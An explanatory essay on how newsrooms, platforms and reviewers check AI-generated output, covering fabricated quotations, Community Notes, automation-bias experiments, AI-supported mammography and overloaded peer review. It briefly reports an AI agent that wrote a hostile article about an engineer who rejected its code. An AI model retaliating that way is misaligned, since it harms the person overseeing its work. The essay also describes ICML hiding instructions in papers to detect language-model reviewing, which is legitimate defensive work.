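Cyca objects that the wording makes the episode sound like haste. Cyca considers copying quotations from a generative tool a different and more troubling error, which newspapers should treat as seriously as any other fabrication. The objection has some force, since the Times declined to say whether its articles may contain AI-generated text as long as someone checks it for errors. But a stiffer penalty works only on reporters who know they are taking a risk, and a reporter who believes the tool has returned a transcript doesn't think of copying from it as fabrication. Requiring someone to hear or read every quotation at its source would have caught this error whatever the reporter believed.

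A reader called Iris did trace the quote, and on 15 April told the reporter on the social network Bluesky that none of Poilievre's March speeches seemed to contain the words. The correction came 16 days later. The Times explained that the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user, so nobody at the newspaper was looking where Iris had posted a correct and specific report of the error. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the original had also run in print, on page A7, where it could not be edited afterward.

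### Rules about labels

In February 2026, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica broke its clear rule on AI text by publishing a story with fake quotations generated by an AI tool. The story quoted and was about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then generated a hostile article about him. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Shambaugh himself pointed out the fake quotations, and that the site dismissed the reporter, who covered AI. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, the site took the story down after two days, and its editor-in-chief wrote that the story had broken a policy requiring clear labels on AI-generated material.

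That policy concerns where a text comes from, so a labeled quotation can still be false, though the label would have shown an editor which sentences to trace. The policy also depends on the reporter knowing that the words came from a machine and admitting it, so it is weakest when an editor most needs it.

The Wall Street Journal, by contrast, lets opinion writers use AI without disclosing it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*). EU law similarly exempts AI text from labelling if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. One defense of not requiring disclosure is that a false claim needs catching whoever wrote it, but this assumes that editors trace the claims in every piece, including those they have no particular reason to suspect.

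Tracing quotations won't catch unmarked copying, either. Cyca mentions a freelance critic who used AI for parts of a book review in The New York Times. The tool had copied from a Guardian review of the same book. The copied sentences had no quotation marks, so a fact-checker tracing quotations would have missed them.

Outsiders found most of these errors. Known failures can show how a check fails, but not how often checks catch errors, because an invented quotation that an editor stops before publication usually doesn't become a story. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases, notes that commissioning editors sometimes unmask fake contributors before publication. Errors that nobody notices are also missing from the list. After the journal *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article that falsely cited six scholars, its editor notified them. One of them, the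 Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, told Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) that most hallucinated citations probably never come to light.

### What comes in from outside

Some text reaches readers without passing through the newsroom. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement with a recommended reading list, and more than half of the books on it did not exist. King Features, which supplies ready-made pages to newspapers, had hired the writer, Marco Buscaglia. He had used AI for research and had not checked the results (Fortune, 2025).

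The Sun-Times said in a statement, quoted in The A.V. Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop*, that the supplement was "not created by, or approved by, the Sun-Times newsroom". This is a fair defence of its journalists, but it also describes the fault, because the newspaper let the supplement through its action gate while leaving verification to a supplier. Buscaglia said that he normally checked AI material but had not done so this time. Nobody checked after him, so his lapse was enough to let the list into print. Looking up the titles in any library catalogue would have exposed it.

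Editors also assume that a contributor exists. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author who, according to Tobitt's list, aroused no suspicion until an invoice arrived in a different name. Wired caught a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, in the same way. In both cases, editors had read the prose closely enough to commission or publish it, but they discovered the fraud because the name on a document didn't match.

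Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, withdrew an article because it couldn't resolve its doubts about the identity of the contributor, who wrote as Daniel Robson. Requiring positive confirmation in this way will sometimes mean that a real author loses a publication. But leaving an article up until someone proves that it is fake rewards the people who are best at hiding the evidence.

An editor's name on a site is no evidence that a person read the articles, because the editor may be fictitious as well. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) describes We News, a site with AI-generated reporters and editors. Its "Quebec correspondent", Geneviève Tremblay, had been covering several stories a day. One Friday in October, all the site's reporters and editors were sending out error messages.

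Even a careful check against the source can miss an error if the source is wrong. Cyca once edited a story that gave the wrong size for a new protected area in Nunavut because the official press release had the wrong figure. A fact-checker comparing the two would have found that they agreed. Schellmann and colleagues distinguish authentication from verification, using a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school. *Authentication* establishes that the photograph is real, while *verification* establishes what it shows, such as whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. The journalists had to consult experts to verify that.

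Generative AI makes facts harder to check because it can now fake the websites, records and voices that reporters used to check against. To establish one fact, a reporter must first establish several others, such as whether a website really belongs to the organisation it names. A reporter can follow the procedure correctly and still be wrong if they trace a quotation to a convincing fake website.

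### Where AI finds and people confirm

Reporters can still use AI. Schellmann and colleagues say that many news organisations used AI and machine-learning tools to go through the Epstein files, the mass of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and broke stories with what they found. A search tool suits this work because, if a reporter reads each document it points to, a false lead wastes ten minutes and never reaches readers. The tool may also miss an important document, and checking the leads it found won't reveal that.

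Cyca opposes using generative AI for journalism but uses software to transcribe interviews. Cyca writes that journalists know not to trust such a transcript word for word, but use it to find the right passage in the recording and then transcribe that passage by hand.

The search for Poilievre's remarks began as this kind of task. The tool had found a speech and supplied a link. If it had returned only the link, the reporter would have had to open the video to get a quotation. A newsroom could set up its tools to return only a page number or a time in a recording, leaving the reporter to copy the words from the source. This would be less convenient, but skipping the check would take more work than doing it.

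The Associated Press's 2023 guidance gives staff a good general rule, which is to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. That makes the output a signal, with the same standing as an anonymous email. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the newspaper group McClatchy tells its journalists nearly the opposite about its "Content Scaling Agent", saying that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". A reporter who believes this has no reason to compare the output with the original story, so the output becomes a trusted signal before anyone has looked at it.

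A low error rate on one kind of summary is weak evidence of a low error rate on another. Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article* describes a 2025 test by a New York University team under Schellmann. Most of the models tested, which are now well out of date, wrote short summaries of local government meetings with almost no hallucinations, but the team found AI poor at summarising documents and scientific research for reporters.

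*The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that the Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI for "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories, and that an error got through despite guardrails. An editor should catch such an error by comparing the summary with the original story. With perhaps eight claims to check and the source open in the next window, this is about as easy as editorial verification gets. Guardrails on what an AI may write can lower p, the share of faulty drafts, but they don't raise the catch rate, which depends on whether the editor makes the comparison or reads the summary alone and finds it plausible.

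According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search*, the newspaper began in August 2026 to show AI summaries built only from its own journalism to a small share of the readers who search its site. Editors have reviewed the articles being summarized, but if software writes a new summary for each search, no editor can review it before the reader sees it. The false Poilievre quotation was also a summary of real remarks, so a reliable source does not guarantee an accurate summary.

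### A gate without an editor

Community Notes, on the social network X, has a verification gate but no editor. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, other volunteers rate them, and software uses the ratings to select which notes everyone will see. In 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes too, but people still rate them. The gate controls only whether a note appears beneath a post, and the post itself is public the whole time.

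If the software simply counted votes, the larger political camp could push through any note it liked. X's published algorithm instead looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and models each rating as:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers each rater's viewpoint by choosing the numbers that best fit everyone's ratings, so it assigns opposite viewpoints to two people who have consistently disagreed about past notes. A note appears if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, according to X's documentation.

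In a simple example, the baseline is 0.3, leniency is ignored, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates a note helpful (1), and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful (0). A helpfulness of 0.2 and a note viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The note therefore stays hidden. Another note averages 0.8 in the first camp and 0.7 in the second. Its helpfulness is 0.45 and its viewpoint is only 0.05, so readers see it.

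Now suppose the first camp outnumbers the second nine to one. The partisan note then averages 0.90 and the other note 0.79, but the partisan note still fails and the other still passes. The real calculation also pulls the scores towards zero, so a note with few ratings is unlikely to pass.

The rule never compares a note with a source. Some raters surely open the link in a note, but the software doesn't record whether they did. The rule measures agreement between camps, which catches some types of error better than others. The camp that a note is slanted against has good reason to look for the flaw. But if an AI-written note gets the date of a court ruling wrong, neither camp has a motive to question it, so both are likely to miss the error. The rule also has a high false rejection rate on divisive subjects, where an accurate note can fail because one camp dislikes it.

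AI note writers could make the first problem worse. A system that learns from which notes have passed will learn to write notes that both camps accept. That should make its notes less partisan, but it may also make their remaining mistakes read more smoothly, like the ones that survived five rounds of editing in Rosenbaum's book.

The published results mostly concern what happens once a note is visible. Schellmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that notes reduce how far posts spread and make people more likely to delete incorrect ones. An incorrect note can also slow a post's spread, so these findings provide little evidence about the gate's accuracy. Schellmann and colleagues also warn that trolls can use the system to supply misleading information and "verify" it. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), a study of what professional fact-checkers think of Community Notes and AI,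 reports both the promise of speed and broad coverage and concerns about accuracy, bias and transparency.

Community notes have spread beyond X. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* describes how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back its partnership with fact-checking organisations and replaced them with community notes, causing a financial crisis among fact-checkers, at least in the United States. Notes can be rated without an editor, but they still need sources to link to. If fewer organisations trace claims professionally, volunteers and AI note writers will have fewer traced claims to cite.

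## Why reviewers defer to automated outputs, and what reduces it

Reviewers approve wrong outputs even when the evidence against them is on the same screen. Psychologists have studied this form of automation bias since the 1990s. Someone who follows wrong advice makes what they call an *error of commission*, and someone who misses a problem because the system didn't flag it makes an *error of omission*. A duty officer who approves a draft warning that names a district outside the storm's path makes an error of commission. An officer who sends no warning because the software didn't draft one, even though the storm is plain on the radar, makes an error of omission.

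The early experiments on deference to automation took place in flight simulators. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe one from 1992 in which an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the instruction, 75% of pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so automation accounts for about two thirds of the errors made with the automated checklist.

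Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) described deference to automation as using an automated recommendation in place of vigilant reasoning. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed it to excessive trust. They found that deference was stronger when a system recommended a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when it didn't show a confidence level for each case. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI. However, a 1998 study found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

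Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Putting the forecast beside the draft may help an officer who wouldn't otherwise have opened it, but it does little for one who has read the forecast and assumes the model is more reliable.

### Why agreement is the easy choice

Checking takes effort, which people try to limit. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that this explains most automation bias, because they found only a weak link between errors of commission and a belief that computers make better decisions. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found the bias even in people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace, so it doesn't depend on multitasking.

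When errors are rare, accepting drafts without checking them looks sensible. If one draft in a hundred is faulty, an officer who checks them all will change nothing in ninety-nine of them. A long run of sound drafts is also evidence that the next one will be sound.

Persuasive writing also makes reviewers more likely to defer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments by Khan and colleagues in which a language model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate. In ordinary use most of a good model's answers are right, so its persuasiveness does less harm overall, but it still doesn't help readers spot the wrong ones.

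### Starting from the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees a proposed answer first tends to adjust it instead of working out a new one, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI system had. The work deserved either 8 or 2, so the proposed grade was three points too low or too high.

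When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if the proposed 5 was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. The paper's headline result, that this gap was 22% larger with the AI label, comes from a regression that puts the difference between the labels at 0.30 points, not the 0.20 between the two averages. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

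Both gaps are about half the size of the original three-point error, even though the list showed the teachers which answers were right. The AI label therefore seems to have mattered less than having a proposed grade. But every teacher saw a proposed grade, so ordinary disagreement about marking may account for some of the gaps.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they disliked it. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and that most didn't want to use it. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the extra deference to a belief that the harsh AI was able and responsible. This seems inconsistent with the low average ratings, but both could be true if the teachers who deferred were mostly those who rated the AI highly. Monash Business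 School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

People may also defer because they see the machine as an authority. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* tested this by having people read abstracts and decide which studies belonged in a literature review. The experiments (2026) involved 977 people in three samples: Western graduate students, Asian bachelor's-degree holders and Western professionals. Some saw an AI recommend an abstract, some saw it disapprove, and some saw no AI opinion. Each abstract also appeared with a prestigious journal's name, a less prestigious one or none. The AI's opinion swayed decisions in all three samples. Prestige had little effect, except that people included more irrelevant abstracts when they carried a prestigious name. The comparison is somewhat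 uneven, though, because the AI's opinion was about whether to include the abstract, and a journal's name is almost no help in deciding that.

In hiring, deference can do harm that no single decision reveals. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people to shortlist candidates for jobs and collected 1,526 usable shortlists. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were White, two were equally qualified and either Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Any shortlist without the unqualified man therefore had a majority from one group.

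In a hiring study, participants without AI advice chose a White majority for high-status jobs 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI was less biased, favouring White candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even participants who called the advice poor moved about 45 percentage points towards non-White candidates when the AI recommended only them. The AI was simulated and a language model wrote the résumés because real hiring data are almost impossible to get, according to University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

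Since the four main candidates were equally qualified, using the AI's advice to break the tie didn't make any one shortlist worse. A reviewer could compare a shortlist with the résumés and find nothing wrong. The bias is visible only across many shortlists, so an employer that relies on a person to approve each one will probably miss it.

### What it costs to disagree

A reviewer can often approve with one click but has to explain or repair whatever they reject. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each worker accepted or rejected one figure for each of ten tables. A random half also had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

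Reviewers who had to type the right value when rejecting a figure accepted more wrong figures than those who only clicked, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% compared with 66%, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The typing requirement is probably still worse for anyone who uses the accepted figures, because accepting wrong figures raises the share of approved outputs that are faulty, while false rejections barely affect it. An organisation could avoid this by letting the reviewer reject with one click and asking somebody else to supply the right value.

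Attitudes to AI and automation, which 1,230 of the workers had reported in a survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures, and sceptics were more accurate even though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers measured these attitudes and did not assign them, so the result doesn't show that making someone more sceptical would make them a better reviewer. The Greek teachers give some reason to doubt that it would, since they disliked the AI as a group and deferred to it anyway.

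A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of the workers made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, too few people may have expected to win it, or many workers may have already been doing their best. Beck and colleagues found that workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer who accepts a figure because they don't understand the rule isn't really deferring, and neither money nor a warning will fix that.

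The experiment also tested the effect of first impressions. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this had no meaningful effect on how they handled the remaining seven. Three figures give far less experience than a year of sound drafts, so the result is weak evidence about an officer who has used the same model every day.

### Trusting too little, and overriding badly

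Some reviewers make the opposite mistake. Research on *algorithm aversion*, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found that people who see an algorithm make an error often stop using its advice, even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists. Showing them AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them patient information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own readings.

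Suppose a radiologist's own reading multiplies the odds of disease by four, and the AI's prediction alone would do the same. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by sixteen. If both are based on the same faint shadow, the second adds almost nothing, and the odds should rise only about fourfold. A radiologist who treats the two as independent and also gives the AI too little weight may stick too closely to their own reading when the AI disagrees and feel too certain when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a person alone or to the AI alone than to a person with AI advice.

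*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight but also made less effort when the AI was confident. So a reviewer can check less carefully because of the AI and then rely too much on their own hasty judgment. Telling reviewers to trust the AI less might make them check more carefully, but also lead them to give its predictions even less weight.

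*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors gained little from access to GPT-4, a model that is now well out of date. Doctors with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the subset of studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. One explanation is that people can recognise a weaker adviser's mistakes but not a stronger one's.

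Frequent overrides are not necessarily a healthy sign, though these results might suggest they are. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a counterexample, Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia judges. Virginia calculates a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If the score is low, a ticked box on the sentencing papers recommends an alternative to prison. Judges complied with the guidelines whether or not they followed the recommendation, and they did not have to give a reason either way.

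Among defendants with the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than White ones. The gap hardly changed when the researchers used an alternative score that took race into account, which suggests that the judges weren't correcting a score that understated Black defendants' risk. The official score was also ten percentage points less likely to classify Black defendants as low-risk than White defendants with the same guideline sentence, so the judges' discretion added to the score's disparity. The study doesn't show that introducing the score made the racial gap worse, since the estimated change was small and not statistically significant.

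Discretion had the opposite effect for young defendants. The score counted their youth against them, while judges treated them more leniently. That leniency was a correction if youth should reduce a sentence, but perhaps not if the only aim is to predict reoffending. An override rate can't show whether it was a correction, or whether the overridden outputs were the faulty ones.

### When the combination worked

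Sweden's MASAI trial is the best evidence that people and AI can do better together in routine work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

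The researchers then followed the women for two years to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These reveal some of the cancers that screening missed. The final results come from Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and the detection rates from an earlier analysis that Sánchez reports:

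| Measure | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the terms used for approvals, the catch rate rose while the false rejection rate stayed at 1.5%, so an all-clear result became stronger evidence of health. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, which follows almost directly from the scoring rule. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader, so scans averaged about 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

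The evidence on missed cancers is weaker than the evidence on detection. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the data rule out its being more than 18% worse. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have caused harm, and the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

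The division of work probably explains much of the success. A radiologist read every scan, and a low score from the AI removed only the second reader. The score mainly determined where to use scarce second readings, and a mistake there did less harm than a mistaken diagnosis would have. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the scores and how much from the marks on the scans.

MASAI is consistent with the experiments in which wrong AI advice misled radiologists. Those experiments measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the overall result with the AI making errors at its normal rate. Suppose a reader working alone is right 80% of the time. With AI advice, the reader is right 95% of the time when the advice is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reader's accuracy rises to 89.5%, despite the serious automation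 bias. If an experimenter makes half of the advice wrong, the reader's accuracy falls to 67.5%. The advice improves the reader's accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 73% of the time.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct way to prevent anchoring is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced overreliance, though people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. The main drawback is that reviewers have to do the whole task themselves, which removes much of the reason for using AI. A duty officer could still do this for the most important part by listing the districts from the forecast before opening the draft.

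Breast screening can keep the readers' judgement separate from the AI's without asking them to do anything extra. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. A low score couldn't reassure the radiologists while they were reading, which guards against the AI's misses, but this design gives up the time that MASAI saved.

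Showing reviewers the case for each of two possible answers can help them when the model is wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but the method had no overall advantage. It may still be worth using where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

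Warning people about AI errors makes them defer less to the AI, but the effect is limited. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked students to diagnose an invented disease from the colour of cells in 60 tissue samples, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. The students then classified another 25 samples without help, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias. In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its errors and reduced the bias that remained afterwards. Telling them that it was right 80% of the time, which is the same information, did less. A general warning about AI errors also reduced the lasting bias in a second experiment. In a third, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made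 more errors than people who had worked alone.

Training has a weaker record. Sánchez describes a trial in which erroneous model advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. In the hiring study, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they chose candidates. This raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the grading study, is developing a course to show teachers when their own judgement is likely to fail, but has not reported results.

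Explanations often make reviewers defer more, although they are a popular remedy for deference. Lumbroso summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vicente and Matute describe the wider evidence as mixed and cite a meta-analysis that found explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI.

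An explanation can mislead. Suppose the model writes that it included the third district because gusts there will exceed 100 km/h. If it misread the forecast, the explanation repeats the mistake in a more convincing form. The explanation helps the officer only if they look up the third district in the forecast, which is easier when it gives the table and row than when it describes the model's general approach.

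The type of explanation matters. Lumbroso reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that showing similar examples improved people's decisions, while showing how much each factor counted did not. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

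Having a source doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. People who already expect an answer to be right tend to look for support and find some. This kind of research is quite different from comparing a quotation with a recording, where the words either match or don't. A source is most useful when the reviewer knows exactly which claim to check against it and what would show that the claim is false.

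### A record of what would have changed the decision

Several other proposals are supported only by argument so far. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend tools that add friction so that users stop and reflect before accepting a recommendation. Lumbroso proposes that the record of every consequential choice state "the condition under which it would have gone otherwise", in a form that somebody else can test. The record should also list the alternatives, the choice, who or what made it, the reason, and how confident that person or system was.

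For the third coastal district, the officer might write, "Kept in because the forecast gives gusts of 95 km/h. I would have removed it if they were below 80." A colleague can now check the 95 figure against the forecast and can argue that 80 is the wrong limit. "Checked and approved" would give the colleague nothing to check. An officer who approves every draft without checking it can't honestly name a condition that would have changed the result.

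Reviewers and AI systems can invent a plausible condition, so Lumbroso proposes a two-part test. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether a particular change in the task would change the choice. If an AI made the choice, someone then gives the same model the original and changed tasks, without the record, and compares the results with the prediction. If the choice should have changed and didn't, the stated condition may have played no part in it. If the choice changed when the record gave no reason to expect that, the record may omit the real reason. Lumbroso treats either result as grounds for investigation, since models can also behave inconsistently.

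Nobody can rerun a case with a judge or a duty officer in the same way, because people remember it. The nearest equivalent is to plant an error. If an officer has recorded that they would remove a district with gusts below 80 km/h, the service can later plant a district with gusts of 70 km/h in a draft and see whether the officer removes it.

The proposal is new, and its supporting cases are illustrations from Lumbroso's own work with no comparison group, so they don't show that such records help reviewers catch more errors. Lumbroso also concedes that requiring reasons from the Virginia judges might not have reduced the racial gap, because people can rationalise a decision as easily as they can examine it. Research on accountability suggests that reviewers are less likely to produce an excuse when they are asked for a reason before they decide, for readers whose views they don't know, than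 when they are asked afterwards.

The typing experiment suggests that the form should also ask for a written condition with approvals. If only rejections require one, approving takes less writing, which gives reviewers another reason to approve.

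## When there is more to review than reviewers can read

Most remedies for deference take up the reviewer's time, including a written condition for every approval. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple test of whether reviewers have enough of it. Let V be the number of outputs that arrive for review in a given period, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the total time that reviewers have. They can review everything properly only if:

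V × L ≤ C

Suppose the duty officer has 500 minutes a week for checking and needs five minutes for each draft, which is enough time for 100 drafts. If the model starts producing 300 a week, the officer can read 100 properly and approve the rest unread, or spend a third as long on each. Either way, the catch rate d is likely to fall. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

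The officer's log may not show that the catch rate has fallen, because the number of faults caught can stay the same. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty and a proper reading catches 90% of the faults. With 100 drafts a week, the officer catches nine faulty drafts and misses one. With 300 drafts a week, 30 are faulty. If the officer still reads only 100 drafts, they again catch nine faulty ones and miss one, but another 20 go out unread. The catch rate drops from 90% to 30%, and 21 faulty warnings go out each week instead of one.

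The service sees Vpd errors, which is nine in both cases because the officer reads the same amount. It misses Vp(1 − d) errors, and that number has risen from one to 21. A manager who divides nine rejections by 300 drafts might conclude that the model has improved.

### How long extra capacity lasts

Naito's main result is that a load V × L growing by a constant percentage each year eventually overtakes any capacity that grows by a constant amount. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise fixed, doubling the capacity postpones the overload by ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left before the overload.

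Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" because nobody has tested it by measuring L and C for a real institution. It is meant for fields where errors do severe harm, people are held responsible for them, anyone may submit, and no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct. The main examples are patent examination, court filings and peer review.

The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether review load compounds while capacity doesn't. Some of Naito's evidence that load compounds is weak. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, but, as Naito acknowledges, that is a one-time increase. If every researcher's output rose that much once and then levelled off, doubling the number of reviewers would solve the problem permanently.

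Submissions to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, are better evidence. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. That is growth of about 56% a year, and at that rate doubling reviewing capacity would keep up with submissions for only 19 months.

ICML also requires qualified authors who submit papers to review other people's, so reviewing capacity grows with the number of submissions. These reviewers may lack expertise in the papers they are assigned. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes how language technology conferences have lowered the bar for reviewers, who often have to judge many papers on unfamiliar topics. Late reviewers risk having their own papers rejected, which gives them a much stronger reason to finish on time than to read closely.

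More accurate models don't necessarily help either. In Naito's example, the number of applications triples while the error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much good the additional sound approvals do, which the example leaves out.

### What gets through peer review

Some reviewers cope by handing part of the work to AI. ICML 2026 banned AI use for some reviewers and let others use it to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway. Kim and colleagues report that workload was a common reason for breaking the rules.

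The conference tried to catch offenders by hiding instructions in the papers that told a language model to include two random phrases in its output. This flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. In a sample, a classifier of AI-written text rated only 52% of reviews for papers covered by the ban as human-written. The two figures measure different things, since the hidden instructions work only if a reviewer uploads the paper to a language model. A classifier also can't show whether a person or the AI judged the paper. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that in many reviews a person probably made the judgement and AI polished the text.

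Kim and colleagues also assigned some papers to the two policies at random. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were almost identical. This suggests that neither policy put authors at a disadvantage, but a conference can accept the same share of papers while its reviewers catch fewer errors. Reviewers may have caught few errors to begin with, since only one of 79 human reviews in an earlier experiment they cite identified a flaw planted in a paper.

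Invented references are easier to count than flawed arguments, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from four collections of papers. They estimated that those collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025, based on how far the share of references without a match had risen above its level before language models became common. Moderators at arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, let through about 79% of the invented references in submissions. In a sample of biology preprints, 85% of the invented references remained in the version a journal published.

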